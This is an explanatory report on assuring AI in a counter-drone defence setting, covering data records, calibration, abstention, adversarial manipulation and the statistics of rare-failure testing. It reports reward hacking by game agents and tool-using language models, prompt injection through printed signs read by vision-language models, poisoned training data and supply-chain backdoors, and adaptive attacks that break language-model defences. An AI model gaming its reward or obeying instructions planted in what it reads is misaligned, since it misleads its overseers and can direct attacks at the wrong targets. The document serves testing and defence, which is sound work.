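In reinforcement learning, the reward that a model maximises may differ from what its designers want. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 stories from researchers about surprising AI behaviour. In one, from 2019, the designers of a combat task in the video game StarCraft II rewarded software agents for damaging enemy units, some of which had shields that grew back. The agents learned to let the shields recover so that they could damage them again, instead of finishing off the enemy. Similarly, if the base trained a jammer by giving it a point for every second it jammed a hostile drone, the jammer might learn to keep the drone in the air.

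This still happens with newer models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured how often language models that could use software tools exploited flaws in a task's scoring. The rates ranged from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, a closely related model without R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats this difference as suggestive evidence about the effect of that training, though it comes from only one pair of models. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that a model's behaviour in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another, so a clean result on a benchmark is little evidence of how a jammer will behave.

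### The developer's checks

#### Record the data and what is missing from it

For each batch of data, developers should record the sensor and its settings, the site, the dates, the weather, who labelled the objects, and what rule they used. They can then compare this record with the statement of intended use. At the base, they might find 40,000 images of birds but none of gulls, and only a dozen images of light aircraft at dusk.

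Public data often lack such a record. Lenhard and colleagues examined nine thermal drone datasets and found that only five specified which infrared band the camera used. Some labels were missing, and others marked areas that contained hardly any of the drone. Developers who fill gaps with computer-generated images need to mark them as such, because faulty synthetic data could unpredictably damage a weapon's ability to recognise objects, as Boulanin (2025) warns in *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems*.

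The record should also show which clips come from the same recording. Two clips cut from the same minute of sound are nearly identical, so if one is in the training data and the other in the test data, the test partly measures what the model has memorised. Vilhurin and colleagues avoided this by keeping all clips from one continuous recording in the same set.

Even a complete record doesn't show what the model learned. In one of Lenhard and colleagues' experiments, scenes with buildings made up 43% of the training images, yet the model missed 64% of the drones in such scenes.

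#### Test each condition separately

An average miss rate can hide conditions in which the model performs much worse. The model missed 54% of drones overall, but 12% over water and 68% in urban areas. A buyer would need to know the rate for their own type of site, such as coastal or urban.

A low average error rate can also conceal a high rate for a small group. The 1-in-170 estimate for light aircraft assumed that the model raises false alarms for them no more often than for anything else. The target allows roughly 1.2 false alarms a year. If all of these were for the 60 light aircraft that pass the base each year, the model would flag one in 50 of them and still meet the target, and the base could expect to fire at about one a year. Developers need to measure the error rate for light aircraft separately, using many more recordings than the base could collect in a year.

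Developers can also blank out the object, as Shaya did, and measure how much of the score remains. Another test is to train the model several times and compare the results under unfamiliar conditions. Simulated images help where real ones are scarce. *Multiple Distribution Shift* (Ngu, Taparia and colleagues, 2025) provides sets of simulated aerial images, separated by weather, for such tests.

Testing a model condition by condition cannot reveal a problem in a condition that nobody separated out, and the model may perform worse when conditions combine. *DroneShield-AI* (2026) describes a simulated drone-defence system whose models for judging intent and swarm behaviour fell to 60–62% accuracy when several conditions changed at once, compared with 25% for guessing. The models degraded less than the simpler ones used for comparison, but the paper rightly cautions that this does not make them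 robust.

#### Check whether confidence matches accuracy

A model is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. Among labels with a score of 0.6, about 60% should be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Developers group the labels by score, find the gap between accuracy and average score in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

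ECE = sum over all groups of (n ÷ N) × |accuracy − average score|

Here n is the number of labels in a group and N is the total. Suppose the developers check 200 labels from the base's model:

| Average score | Labels | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 120 | 96 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 50 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.55 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

ECE = (120 ÷ 200 × 0.15) + (50 ÷ 200 × 0.05) + (30 ÷ 200 × 0.05) = 0.11

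The top row matters more here than the total, because an operator is least likely to question labels the model scores at 0.95, and one in five of them is wrong.

The result depends on how the developers group the scores, and it is unreliable with few labels. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) therefore also uses the Brier score, which needs no groups. This score is the average squared difference between the model's probabilities and what the object turned out to be.

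Developers can often correct a model's confidence scores after training. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw outputs by a constant chosen on separate data, which changes the scores but not the predicted labels. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight kinds of image task and found that mixing some unrelated pictures into that separate data made a single model's scores more reliable under distribution shift, but often less reliable in familiar conditions. Averaging several models made the scores more reliable in both settings.

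The proportion of drones in the calibration data matters too. If half the objects in that data are drones, a well-calibrated score of 0.9 means that for every nine drones with that score there is one harmless object. At the base, harmless objects outnumber hostile drones by 99 to one, so for every nine drones with that score there would be 99 harmless objects, and the probability that an object with that score is a drone would be about 8%.

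A well-calibrated model can still be useless. If 1% of the objects at the base were hostile, a model that gave every object a 1% chance of being hostile would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't distinguish a drone from anything else. A model can also be well calibrated overall but give the wrong scores for light aircraft.

#### Detect unfamiliar inputs

A separate detector can compare each new input with the training data and warn if it is too different. Such detectors work best on inputs that are clearly different from the training data and poorly on those that resemble it. In *ICONIC-444* (2026), existing methods given one familiar image and one similar but unfamiliar image would pick out the unfamiliar one between 51% and 81% of the time, depending on the method and task. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Results also depend heavily on which unfamiliar objects the developers choose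 for the test, according to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025). For example, if the base tested its detector on lorries, it would learn little about how well the detector spots paragliders.

A simple rule is sometimes more dependable. Shaya found that accuracy averaged 57% when the radar's viewing angle was 15 degrees from the nearest angle in the training data, and 26% when it was 45 degrees away. The radar's viewing angle is normally known, so the system can refer an image to an analyst when that angle is too far from any in the training data. The base could also stop the model from labelling anything when visibility falls below the 2 km minimum in the model's statement of intended use.

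Other methods check for a gradual change across many inputs, and *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) argues that developers should judge them on speed as well as accuracy. The base tracks about 33 objects a day, so a method that needed 500 objects would take about 15 days to detect the gulls' arrival.

None of these methods catches an error when the input looks ordinary. For example, when the paths of a drone and a light aircraft merge, each radar reading and image may be familiar. An opponent can also design an input to look familiar.

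#### Let the model abstain

A model that can output "unknown" passes doubtful objects to a person. The table shows three settings for the base's system in an average month. The first is the original system, and the figures for the other two are invented to show the pattern.

| Setting | Drones flagged | Drones left to the operator | Drones missed | False alarms | Harmless objects left to the operator |
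|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never abstains | 9.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 9.9 | 0 |
| Abstains sometimes | 9.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2 | 40 |
| Abstains often | 7.0 | 2.95 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 150 |

If the operator identifies every doubtful object in time, it is clearly best to abstain often, because this reduces false alarms to the target of about one in 10,000 harmless objects and misses the fewest drones. But if nobody responds in time, the drones referred to the operator also get through, and the base misses 0.2, 1 or 3 drones a month under the three settings. The last setting refers only about five objects a day, but several may arrive together in an attack.

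Real detectors show a similar trade-off between false alarms and missed drones. One of Lenhard and colleagues' models missed 42% of drones, and 37% of its detections were false. A larger version missed 54%, but only 3% of its detections were false. The developers can measure both rates, but the commander has to choose the balance between them, because that choice determines who bears the risk. Abstention also doesn't prevent confident errors unless another check intervenes, because the model otherwise abstains only when its score is low.

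### Language models in decision support

A language model generates text from patterns it learned from a very large amount of text. Staff might use one to summarise intelligence reports, answer questions about them or turn a commander's instruction into a plan. Boulanin warns that such models fabricate answers, that they might misread an instruction in a way that harms civilians, and that there are no robust methods for evaluating their reliability. The warning is plausible, but Boulanin gives no error rates for military use, so developers would have to measure their own system's error rates.

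Developers can test for fabricated facts by asking the model questions that the supplied documents don't answer. If the reports contain no information about who launched a drone on 3 May, the model should answer that the information is missing. Developers can count how often it names someone anyway. Requiring a source for every statement helps, but the model can cite a real report that doesn't support what it wrote, so someone has to check a sample of the citations against the reports.

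Wording is a problem because ordinary requests are ambiguous. "List active launch sites near the village" does not define "active" or "near". The missile defence analysts asked what "active" meant, but a language model may choose a meaning without asking. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) gave models programming tasks with incomplete descriptions and collected ten answers to each. In 50–73% of cases on one set of tasks, all ten programs did the same thing, so repeating the request did not reveal that it had more than one meaning.

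*Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) reports that models settled on a wrong reading in 3–32% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. It also cites an experiment with ambiguous tasks in which the results of two programs differed on 28% of inputs when the same model wrote both, and on 57% when different models wrote them. Checking with a second model is therefore better than asking the same model again. These figures are for code, and the rates for intelligence questions could be quite different. Developers can reword each test question several ways and compare the answers, but this won't expose a misreading that survives every rewording. For important terms, having the user choose a definition from a list is safer.

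Stale sources are harder to notice, because a summary of an old report can read as smoothly as a summary of a new one. The launch site that had become a flying club could mislead a language model too. If the model finds only an old report, it may write that the field "is a launch site", without giving a date. Three later reports that copied the first would make the claim look better supported. Developers can test whether the model relies on stale sources by putting an old record and a newer correction in different files and checking which one appears in the answer. The surrounding software, not the model, should attach the date of each source. Even then, the answer won't include a correction in a database the model can't reach.

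### How skipped checks show up later

Some problems in service suggest which check the developers left out:

| What people notice | Check that was probably missing |
|---|---|
| Errors rise after technicians fit a new camera, and nobody knows which camera supplied the training images | Record of the data |
| Most false alarms come at dusk or over one stretch of ground | Tests by condition |
| A retrained model has the same test score but makes different mistakes | Comparison of several training runs |
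| Alarms with a score of 0.95 are often wrong | Calibration |
| The system has never answered "unknown", even for a paraglider | Detection of unfamiliar inputs, or abstention |
| A target summary describes a building's former use | Test with old and corrected records |

These signs can have other causes. For example, false alarms at dusk might come from a failing sensor, and a retrained model might differ because someone changed its training data. To tell the causes apart, investigators need the original sensor data, the model's score and the model version for each alarm. If the base keeps only the final labels, investigators can count the mistakes but will struggle to explain them.

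## Guarding against manipulation

When developers measure a model's errors on recordings of birds, weather and ordinary traffic, they assume that nobody is trying to make it fail. An opponent may try to cause an unintended engagement by making a harmless aircraft look hostile, or prevent a proper one by hiding a real drone. Assessors should expect such attempts. *AI and International Security*, a United Nations study by Puscas, points out that the customary law of war permits ruses that break none of its other rules.

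Principle (f) of the list that the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties endorsed in 2019 deals with part of this problem. Under it, States that develop or acquire new weapons in the area of lethal autonomous weapons should consider physical security and other safeguards, "including cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing". This is narrower than the principle on risk assessment, and a program that only ranks targets might fall outside it. A pattern painted on a roof might also fall outside it, because the camera records the pattern accurately and nobody has hacked anything. In 2022, Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States went a little further by listing the same safeguards as good practice at various stages of a weapon's life.

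### Why a low error rate offers little protection

The target for the invented base is one false alarm per 10,000 harmless tracks, or about 1.2 a year. This is an average over the objects that normally fly past, but an opponent who finds one object that the model reliably mislabels can send it as often as they like.

Suppose the opponent wants the base to waste interceptors, and discovers that the model labels a certain cheap balloon as a drone four times in five. They release ten a month:

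False alarms a month = (990 × 1 ÷ 10,000) + (10 × 0.8) = 0.1 + 8 = 8.1

The base now has about 97 false alarms a year, although the model has not changed and its test results for ordinary traffic are still correct. Reducing the chance error rate to one in a million would only lower the number of false alarms from 8.1 to 8.0 a month. Manipulation can also increase the number of missed drones. The system misses one hostile drone every five months by chance. If the opponent fits all ten drones with a covering that makes the model label them as birds nine times in ten, nine will get through every month.

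The opponent may find such a trick quickly. If they have a similar model to experiment on, and each random variation has a 1-in-10,000 chance of fooling it, 10,000 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. A computer trying ten a second would finish in 17 minutes, and a search that learns from each attempt usually needs fewer. The object may also be something that never appears in ordinary traffic, in which case even a perfect score on ordinary traffic would be no evidence that the model could handle it.

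Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors*, compared the effects of random and deliberately designed interference. They trained five detectors to recognise drones from images of their radio transmissions, then added interference to recordings of one type of drone. Random noise barely changed the detectors' scores for that drone, which stayed between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1. Interference of similar power, designed with full knowledge of each detector, reduced the scores to between 0 and 0.08.

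A failure is useful to an opponent only if they can cause it deliberately and repeat it. A momentary flicker on the radar might cause a false alarm that nobody could reproduce. Chance errors still matter to the flying instructor, who flies past the base whether or not anyone is attacking it. But the base needs to assess failures that an opponent causes separately, because it can't calculate their rate from the rate of chance failures.

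### Five routes

#### The scene

An opponent can change what the sensors observe without touching the system, by using decoys or patterns that make a model mislabel an object. In an experiment that Puscas describes, a classifier labelled a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle from various angles and in different light.

Cruder tricks may work too. In one of Puscas's hypothetical scenarios, an opponent paints military insignia on civilian buses and disguises the real military vehicles. The operators notice the mistake and hold fire, but they also switch off the target-recognition software, which still helps the opponent.

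#### The signal

Whoever sends a transponder code or broadcast position can falsify it. False signals could make a civilian drone look like an attacker, or make a hostile drone appear to have flight clearance.

Interfering signals can also hide a drone from detectors. In a second experiment, Gazit and colleagues transmitted their interference in an office, with drones 3 to 7 metres from the receiver. The detectors missed fewer than 10% of the chosen drone's signals without interference, but 71% to 100% with it. They still picked up most signals from the other three drones, so an operator might not have realised that anything was wrong.

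Other inputs slow a model down without changing its labels. If the base's system took several extra seconds to classify each object, a fast drone might get through before anyone could respond.

#### The training data

Someone who can alter the training data can build an error into the model. Puscas imagines an intruder changing which vehicles are labelled as enemy in the data. The system then identifies civilian buses as military vehicles with high confidence, and remote operators, working quickly, approve the strikes. A calibration test would not reveal the problem if its labels came from the same altered data.

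If the base retrains its model on its own recordings, anyone who flies past can add training examples, so the opponent may not need to break in. *AI-driven Intrusion Detection for UAV in Smart Urban Ecosystems* (2026), a survey of ways to protect drones, warns that poisoned data can compromise detection thresholds during updates.

#### The software supply

Training a large model is expensive, so developers often adapt one that another company has already trained. If someone has tampered with the original, the developers may copy the fault into their own system. A contractor who trains a model for them could also teach it to misclassify particular targets.

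The Defense Science Board warned in a study of the cyber supply chain that tampering with a weapon's electronics can have lasting effects, because weapons often keep the same configuration for years. The resulting failures can be hard to distinguish from ordinary electrical or mechanical ones. Shared software also makes each weakness more useful to an opponent. If every American base used the single counter-drone product that officials hope to field, a trick that worked at one base would probably work at others.

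#### Text read by a language model

Some experimental robots and drones choose their actions using a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text. Such a model may follow words in the camera image as if they were instructions. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested this with printed signs and a real robotic vehicle. With a GPT model in control, the rate of the wrong decision the signs were meant to cause rose from 4% to 88% when the sign was on another vehicle, and to 92.5% when it stood separately. With InternVL, another model, the rate rose from 17% to 54% and 42% respectively. In one case, the GPT model's written explanation mentioned the danger of a collision but still recommended moving forward because of the sign.

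In a simulated drone search for a police car, words on a civilian car led the software to mistake it for the police car. A targeting system that made the same mistake could direct an attack at the wrong vehicle. Software that summarises intelligence is also vulnerable if an opponent can add a document to its files, because the document could contain false claims or instructions to the model.

### From the laboratory to the field

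Attacks that work on a researcher's computer often fail against a complete system. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published methods of hiding road signs on four commercial car models. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6%. On the commercial cars, the average was 6.7%, and 28 of 30 test combinations had no effect. However, some attacks worked every time against certain functions, so the low average understates the risk to anyone who relies on those functions.

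One likely reason for the failures was that the cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had passed it, so an attacker had to fool the camera on every look to hide a sign but only once to fake one. If a trick has an independent 50% chance of working on each of ten looks, it has about a 0.1% chance of hiding a sign and a 99.9% chance of faking one.

The base's tracking software would have the same weakness if it kept the label "drone" after the model had assigned it once. Drones would be hard to hide, but an opponent could easily provoke an attack on something harmless. The designers could require the model to assign the label on at least eight of ten looks, which would cut an opponent's chance of faking a drone to about 5%. But the chance of hiding one would then rise to about 95%, so the designers would need another way to detect hidden drones.

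Results for aerial cameras are less reassuring. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) compared printed patterns designed to hide cars from above. In simulation, strips around a car reduced the detector's confidence by 86%, and a roof pattern reduced it by 73%. Outdoors, from heights of about 40 and 60 metres, the roof pattern generally worked better, so a tester who relied on the simulation would have concentrated on the wrong pattern. The roof pattern reduced confidence outdoors by 25% to 80%, depending on the car and conditions.

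These results come from one older type of detector and three cars, and the attackers had full knowledge of the detector. Woo and Lee cite an earlier paper by Du and colleagues (2022) for the outdoor figures. The figures measure confidence, so a detector may still report a car if its reduced score stays above the detector's threshold.

Other work has found stronger effects. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that its patterns still worked after they were printed and placed in real scenes. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) describes success rates above 80% for printed patterns designed to allow for changes in altitude, angle and light.

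There is very little evidence from combat. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, says nobody has demonstrated these "theoretical" attacks in operational settings, and that the security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems are largely unknown. An assessor at the base can't use a success rate measured in a car park or an office as the probability of an attack. The experiments are more useful as a list of attacks to try on the base's own system.

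### Defences against attackers who adapt

Many defences do well against known attacks but fail once someone studies them. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences against patterns that hide people from cameras, using 13 attack methods and 11 detectors. The patterns reduced the detectors' average score to 31 out of 100, and the best defence raised it to 77.

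The researchers then designed patterns to get past particular defences. One, SAC, failed easily, while another, PAD, largely held up. But PAD took about 30 seconds to process each image, during which a drone flying at 20 metres a second would cover 600 metres. It also did worse than many other defences in a test with 30 printed patterns, because it tended to mistake people for patterns. A buyer would therefore need to know how fast a defence runs and how it affects ordinary images, as well as how well it resists attack.

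Zheng and colleagues retrained existing defences on a wider range of patterns, which raised the defences' scores by about 15 points on average. The retrained defences also did better against two kinds of pattern left out of the training, although one defence improved by only four points on one of them.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 defences for language models. Most of the defences had originally looked almost perfect, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) explains that fixed tests are too easy because their prompts never change, while an attacker can read each reply and learn where the defence is weak.

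Defences can still make attacks slower and more expensive. Puscas cautions that closing one weakness may leave others open, and that training a model heavily against one attack can make it less resistant to others. The base should therefore assume that some attacks will fool the model, and design the rest of the system to limit their effects.

### A procedure for the defender

#### List what an opponent can reach and would gain

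The base can start by listing every input to the system, including those that arrive months before an engagement. For each input, the team asks who could alter it, why they would want to, and what might reveal them.

| Input | Who could reach it | What they might gain | Possible warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera image | Anyone who can fly or place an object nearby | A hidden drone or a wasted interceptor | Camera and radar disagree |
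| Broadcast position | Anyone with a suitable transmitter | An attack on a civilian drone | The position doesn't match the radar track |
| Training recordings | People who fly past, and staff who label the data | A lasting blind spot | A second team labels a sample differently |
| Software update | The supplier and its subcontractors | The same fault at every base | Labels change on a fixed set of test images |
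| Intelligence report | Anyone whose text reaches the files | A false entry in a target list | No independent source supports the claim |

The team should rank possible manipulations by how much an opponent would gain and how easily they could carry them out. How often a manipulation has happened before is a poor guide, because an opponent may save a good trick for a major attack. A lack of expertise may not stop them. In one study that Puscas cites, researchers built several versions of an attack in an afternoon, each with fewer than 20 lines of code.

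#### Test with a team playing the opponent

In adversarial testing, a team tries to make the system fail and changes its approach as it learns. DARPA's SABER programme aims to build such a team for military AI. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the team must consider effects on several sensors, and DARPA gives it different amounts of information about the system to see how much difference this access makes.

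AFCEA, an association for defence communications and electronics, reports that the plan includes four exercises in nine months, with repeated tests on uncrewed ground vehicles. The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told DARPA there was no well-developed way to test fielded systems like this. Bastian also wants to learn how an opponent could combine attacks. At the base, for example, a false position might make an operator more willing to believe a false label from the camera.

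The base's team could begin with attacks that require no access to the model. *AI-driven Intrusion Detection for UAV in Smart Urban Ecosystems* recommends testing cameras with small, partly hidden targets, moving backgrounds, changing light, and simple reflective patterns that resemble birds. The team could then repeat the tests with access to the model, in case an opponent steals a copy. After every fix, the team needs a chance to try to bypass the new defence. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tests web-browsing software this way, allowing attackers up to ten rounds of queries and refining the attacks separately for each defence.

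The report to the commander should describe the worst failure the team could repeat, what the team knew beforehand, and how many attempts it needed. An average over all attempts would hide the one trick an opponent would use. If the team finds nothing in two weeks, it has shown only that the system can resist that team for two weeks. Reviewers should be sceptical if the team tried only published attacks, or if nobody retested the system after the developers fixed it.

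#### Cross-check independent sensors

Suppose the base will fire only if both the camera model and a radio detector report a drone. The camera model mistakes the balloon for a drone 80% of the time, but the radio detector wrongly reports a drone for only one harmless object in 100. If the errors are independent, each balloon has a 0.8% chance of being fired on, and ten balloons a month would cause about one false engagement a year, instead of 96 with the camera model alone.

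Checking one source against another does not help if the same trick fools both. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* warns that a specially made object can fool several types of sensor at once. Two sources may also share a weakness that is hard to see from the control room. For example, an airspace display that takes its positions from aircraft broadcasts cannot confirm that those broadcasts are true.

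Requiring agreement also makes it easier to hide a drone, since an opponent has to fool only one sensor. Even when no one is trying to fool them, two sensors that each detect 98% of hostile drones will both detect only about 96% of them. The base could let either sensor raise an alarm but require both to agree before the system recommends firing. An operator with a separate camera would examine the objects that only one sensor reported.

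#### Protect data and updates

The developers' record of the data should also show who supplied each batch and who changed any label. They need a test set that the people preparing the training data can't alter. New recordings from the base should be checked before anyone trains on them, because an opponent may have staged some of the flights.

The base can require every update to carry a digital signature, which shows that the file came from the supplier and that nobody has changed it since. A signature does not reveal tampering that happened before the supplier signed the file, so technicians should also run the old and new models on the same recordings, investigate unexpected differences, and keep the old version in case they need to restore it. This check could still miss a hidden trigger if none of the recordings contains it.

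Language models need a firm separation between instructions and evidence. Burbano and colleagues point out that authenticating instructions works only where there is a known set of trusted people, so it doesn't work on a public street. A base can list the people trusted to give commands, but it can't do the same for intelligence, some of which comes from enemies. The surrounding software should therefore stop the model from changing a target list or sending an order on its own, whatever instructions a document contains.

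#### Choose a safe response when sources disagree

The designers should decide in advance what happens when the camera detects a drone but the radio detector does not, or when a broadcast position does not match the radar track. If there is time, the operator can hold fire, call the control tower and look through the separate camera. If an interceptor is already in flight, the system can divert it to empty ground until someone resolves the discrepancy.

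Holding fire when the sensors disagree is usually safer for passing aircraft, but an opponent who knows this rule could make them disagree to protect an attacking drone. The base therefore also needs defences that work without identifying the object, such as nets over the fuel tanks and an alarm that sends people to shelter. The opposing team should test this fallback too, by making the sensors disagree during a simulated attack and seeing how long the base can protect itself.

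## What testing can and cannot show

The invented base has a target of at most one false alarm per 10,000 harmless tracks, based on how many false alarms a year its commander can tolerate. Suppose testers run the finished system for a month with its interceptors disarmed, and it raises no false alarm in 990 harmless tracks. A system with a false alarm rate of 1 in 330, thirty times the target, would also produce this result in about one month in twenty. The test is therefore good evidence that the system is not very bad, but it provides almost no evidence that the system meets the target.

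### How long a clean test has to be

If a system's false alarm rate is p, the chance that it handles n harmless tracks in a row without a false alarm is (1 − p)^n. The testers want a test so long that a system at the target rate, or worse, would pass no more than 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For a rate of 1 in 10,000, this gives 29,956 harmless tracks without a false alarm. At 990 tracks a month, the test takes about 30 months.

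When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, so the number of clean trials needed is roughly 3 divided by the rate. Here that is 3 ÷ 0.0001, or 30,000. Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials likewise gives an upper limit on the rate. After 990 clean tracks, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3 ÷ 990, or about 1 in 330.

"95% confidence" means that a system that missed the target would have failed the test at least 95% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this system meets the target, because that also depends on how good such systems usually are. The confidence level is also a choice. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the American research organisation RAND, note that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for vehicle components. At 50%, the base would need only about 6,900 clean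 tracks, or seven months, but a system exactly at the target would pass half the time.

The testers can also plan for some failures. Each row below is a test that a system at the target rate has a 5% chance of passing:

| False alarms allowed | Harmless tracks needed | Time at the base | Chance of passing if the true rate is half the target | Chance of passing if it is a tenth of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
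| 0 | 29,956 | 30 months | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | About 47,400 | 48 months | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | About 63,000 | 64 months | 39% | 97% |

The shortest test fails many good systems, including nearly four in five of those with half the permitted error rate. A longer test is fairer but takes years. The testers have to choose a row of the table before they start. If they plan a test that allows no false alarms, get one, and then extend the test to 47,400 tracks, a system with exactly the permitted error rate has about an 8% chance of passing either the original test or the extended one.

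Testing would take much longer for the objects that matter most. Only 60 light aircraft pass the base each year, so observing 29,956 of them would take about 500 years. The base can't wait that long to show that the system is safe for the flying instructor, so it also needs safeguards that don't depend on the model.

Testing for missed drones is quicker because the requirement is less strict. To show that the system misses fewer than 2% of hostile drones, the testers need 149 in a row without a miss. At ten hostile drones a month, that would take 15 months, but the testers can fly their own drones instead of waiting. A system that misses exactly 2% will pass only one time in twenty, so developers who want a test to confirm the 2% limit need to build a system that does better than that.

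### What the calculation assumes

The arithmetic depends on three assumptions, and the base would probably break all of them.

The trials have to be independent, meaning that an error on one track doesn't make an error on another more likely. But a flock of storks might produce 40 tracks in ten minutes, all against the same sky, and a model that gets one right will probably get them all right. Suppose that tracks always came in groups of ten, and that the model got each group either all right or all wrong. The 29,956 tracks would then count as only about 3,000 independent trials, and the error-free test would show only that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000.

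Test conditions also have to match the conditions of use. Thirty months of testing in the desert would include every season at least twice, but if testers shut the system down during sandstorms to protect the cameras, the results don't show how it behaves in them. They also don't show how it would behave on the coast, or against an opponent who looks for objects that the model mislabels.

The third assumption is that the software doesn't change. If the supplier sends an update every three months, each version handles only 2,970 harmless tracks, enough to show a rate below about 1 in 1,000. Combining the results from ten versions gives their average rate, but the commander needs to know the rate for the latest version, which could be the worst.

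Testers also have to notice the failures. They can check every alarm to find the false ones, but a missed drone raises no alarm, so they need an independent record of what flew past to count the misses. In the system's own log, a drone that it labelled as a bird will appear as a harmless object that it handled correctly.

### 275 million miles

Developers of driverless cars met this problem earlier and on a larger scale. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. Using the same formula, Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without killing anyone to show, at 95% confidence, that they were no more dangerous than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, testers would have to count about 96 deaths. At the human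 death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles at the time.

A contributor to an engineers' mailing list asked in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* why the fleet should have only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars drove for an hour a day on 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but a fleet that large would be driving in ordinary traffic, and the 96 people killed in the calculation would be members of the public.

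Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its passenger service had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that injured someone than human drivers in the same areas. They were in about three crashes that caused a serious injury or death, while about 58 would be expected at the human rate. These differences are too large to be explained by chance.

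Waymo has not passed the RAND test, even though its 271 million miles are close to the required 275 million, because the test allows no deaths. The company does not report fatal crashes separately and acknowledges that it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on them. Ten years after the RAND study, Waymo, the most experienced operator, can show that its cars cause far fewer injuries but can't yet show the same for deaths alone.

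The Waymo figures also illustrate the three assumptions. They cover city streets but not freeways, in places with little snow, and they aren't adjusted for the time of day. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars use only roads the company has mapped in advance. Waymo pools the data from all its software releases because dividing the miles among them would leave too few for each. The average also combines different kinds of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by 48%.

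The company did the analysis itself, though it publishes the data so that others can repeat the work. A study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 68% fewer crashes over about 50 million miles. The Drive's report on that study emphasizes the limits of the data as the main lesson. The lower figure covers crashes of every severity, so the two results are compatible.

Waymo gathered most of this evidence after it had put the cars into service. The company says that the crash data do not establish whether a new release is safe enough, and that it decides this beforehand with a safety case and other tests. The base can't gather evidence about a weapon by letting it fire at passing traffic. But it can run the system with its interceptors disarmed for as long as it likes and count the false alarms without hurting anyone.

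### Looking for rare failures faster

#### Simulation that steers towards failure

A simulator can run more light aircraft flights past the base in one night than will actually take place in a century. If it picks conditions at random, though, most of those flights will be easy and teach the testers nothing. A search program does better by using each result to choose the next flight.

The program simulates a pass and scores how close the model came to labelling the aircraft as a drone. It then makes a slight change, such as to the aircraft's height, its angle of bank, the haze or the position of the sun. If the score rises, it keeps the change and tries another. After a few hundred passes, it may find a case that the model labels as a drone, such as a small aircraft banking in front of a low sun with its wings edge-on to the camera.

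Without further guidance, such a search tends to find absurd cases, like an aircraft flying sideways in a hurricane. One version, adaptive stress testing, therefore also rewards the program for choosing likely conditions. Engineers used it to look for near-collisions in simulations of ACAS X, a system that warns airline pilots of other aircraft. The method finds failures that developers can fix, but it doesn't produce a failure rate, and a search that finds no failures may not have covered the conditions that cause them.

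#### Weighted sampling

To get a rate, testers can simulate dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then correct for having done so. Suppose the search has shown that a low sun causes trouble, and that 1% of light aircraft pass the base in such light. The testers simulate 10,000 passes, half of them with a low sun. Each false alarm then counts in proportion to how common its conditions really are:

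| Light | Share of real passes | Share of simulated passes | Weight | Simulated passes | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | 1% | 50% | 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02 | 5,000 | 25 |
| Any other | 99% | 50% | 0.99 ÷ 0.5 = 1.98 | 5,000 | 0 |

Estimated rate = (25 × 0.02 + 0 × 1.98) ÷ 10,000 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000

If the testers had simulated 10,000 passes in their natural proportions, about 100 would have had a low sun, and the expected number of false alarms would have been 0.5. They would probably have seen one false alarm or none, and learned very little.

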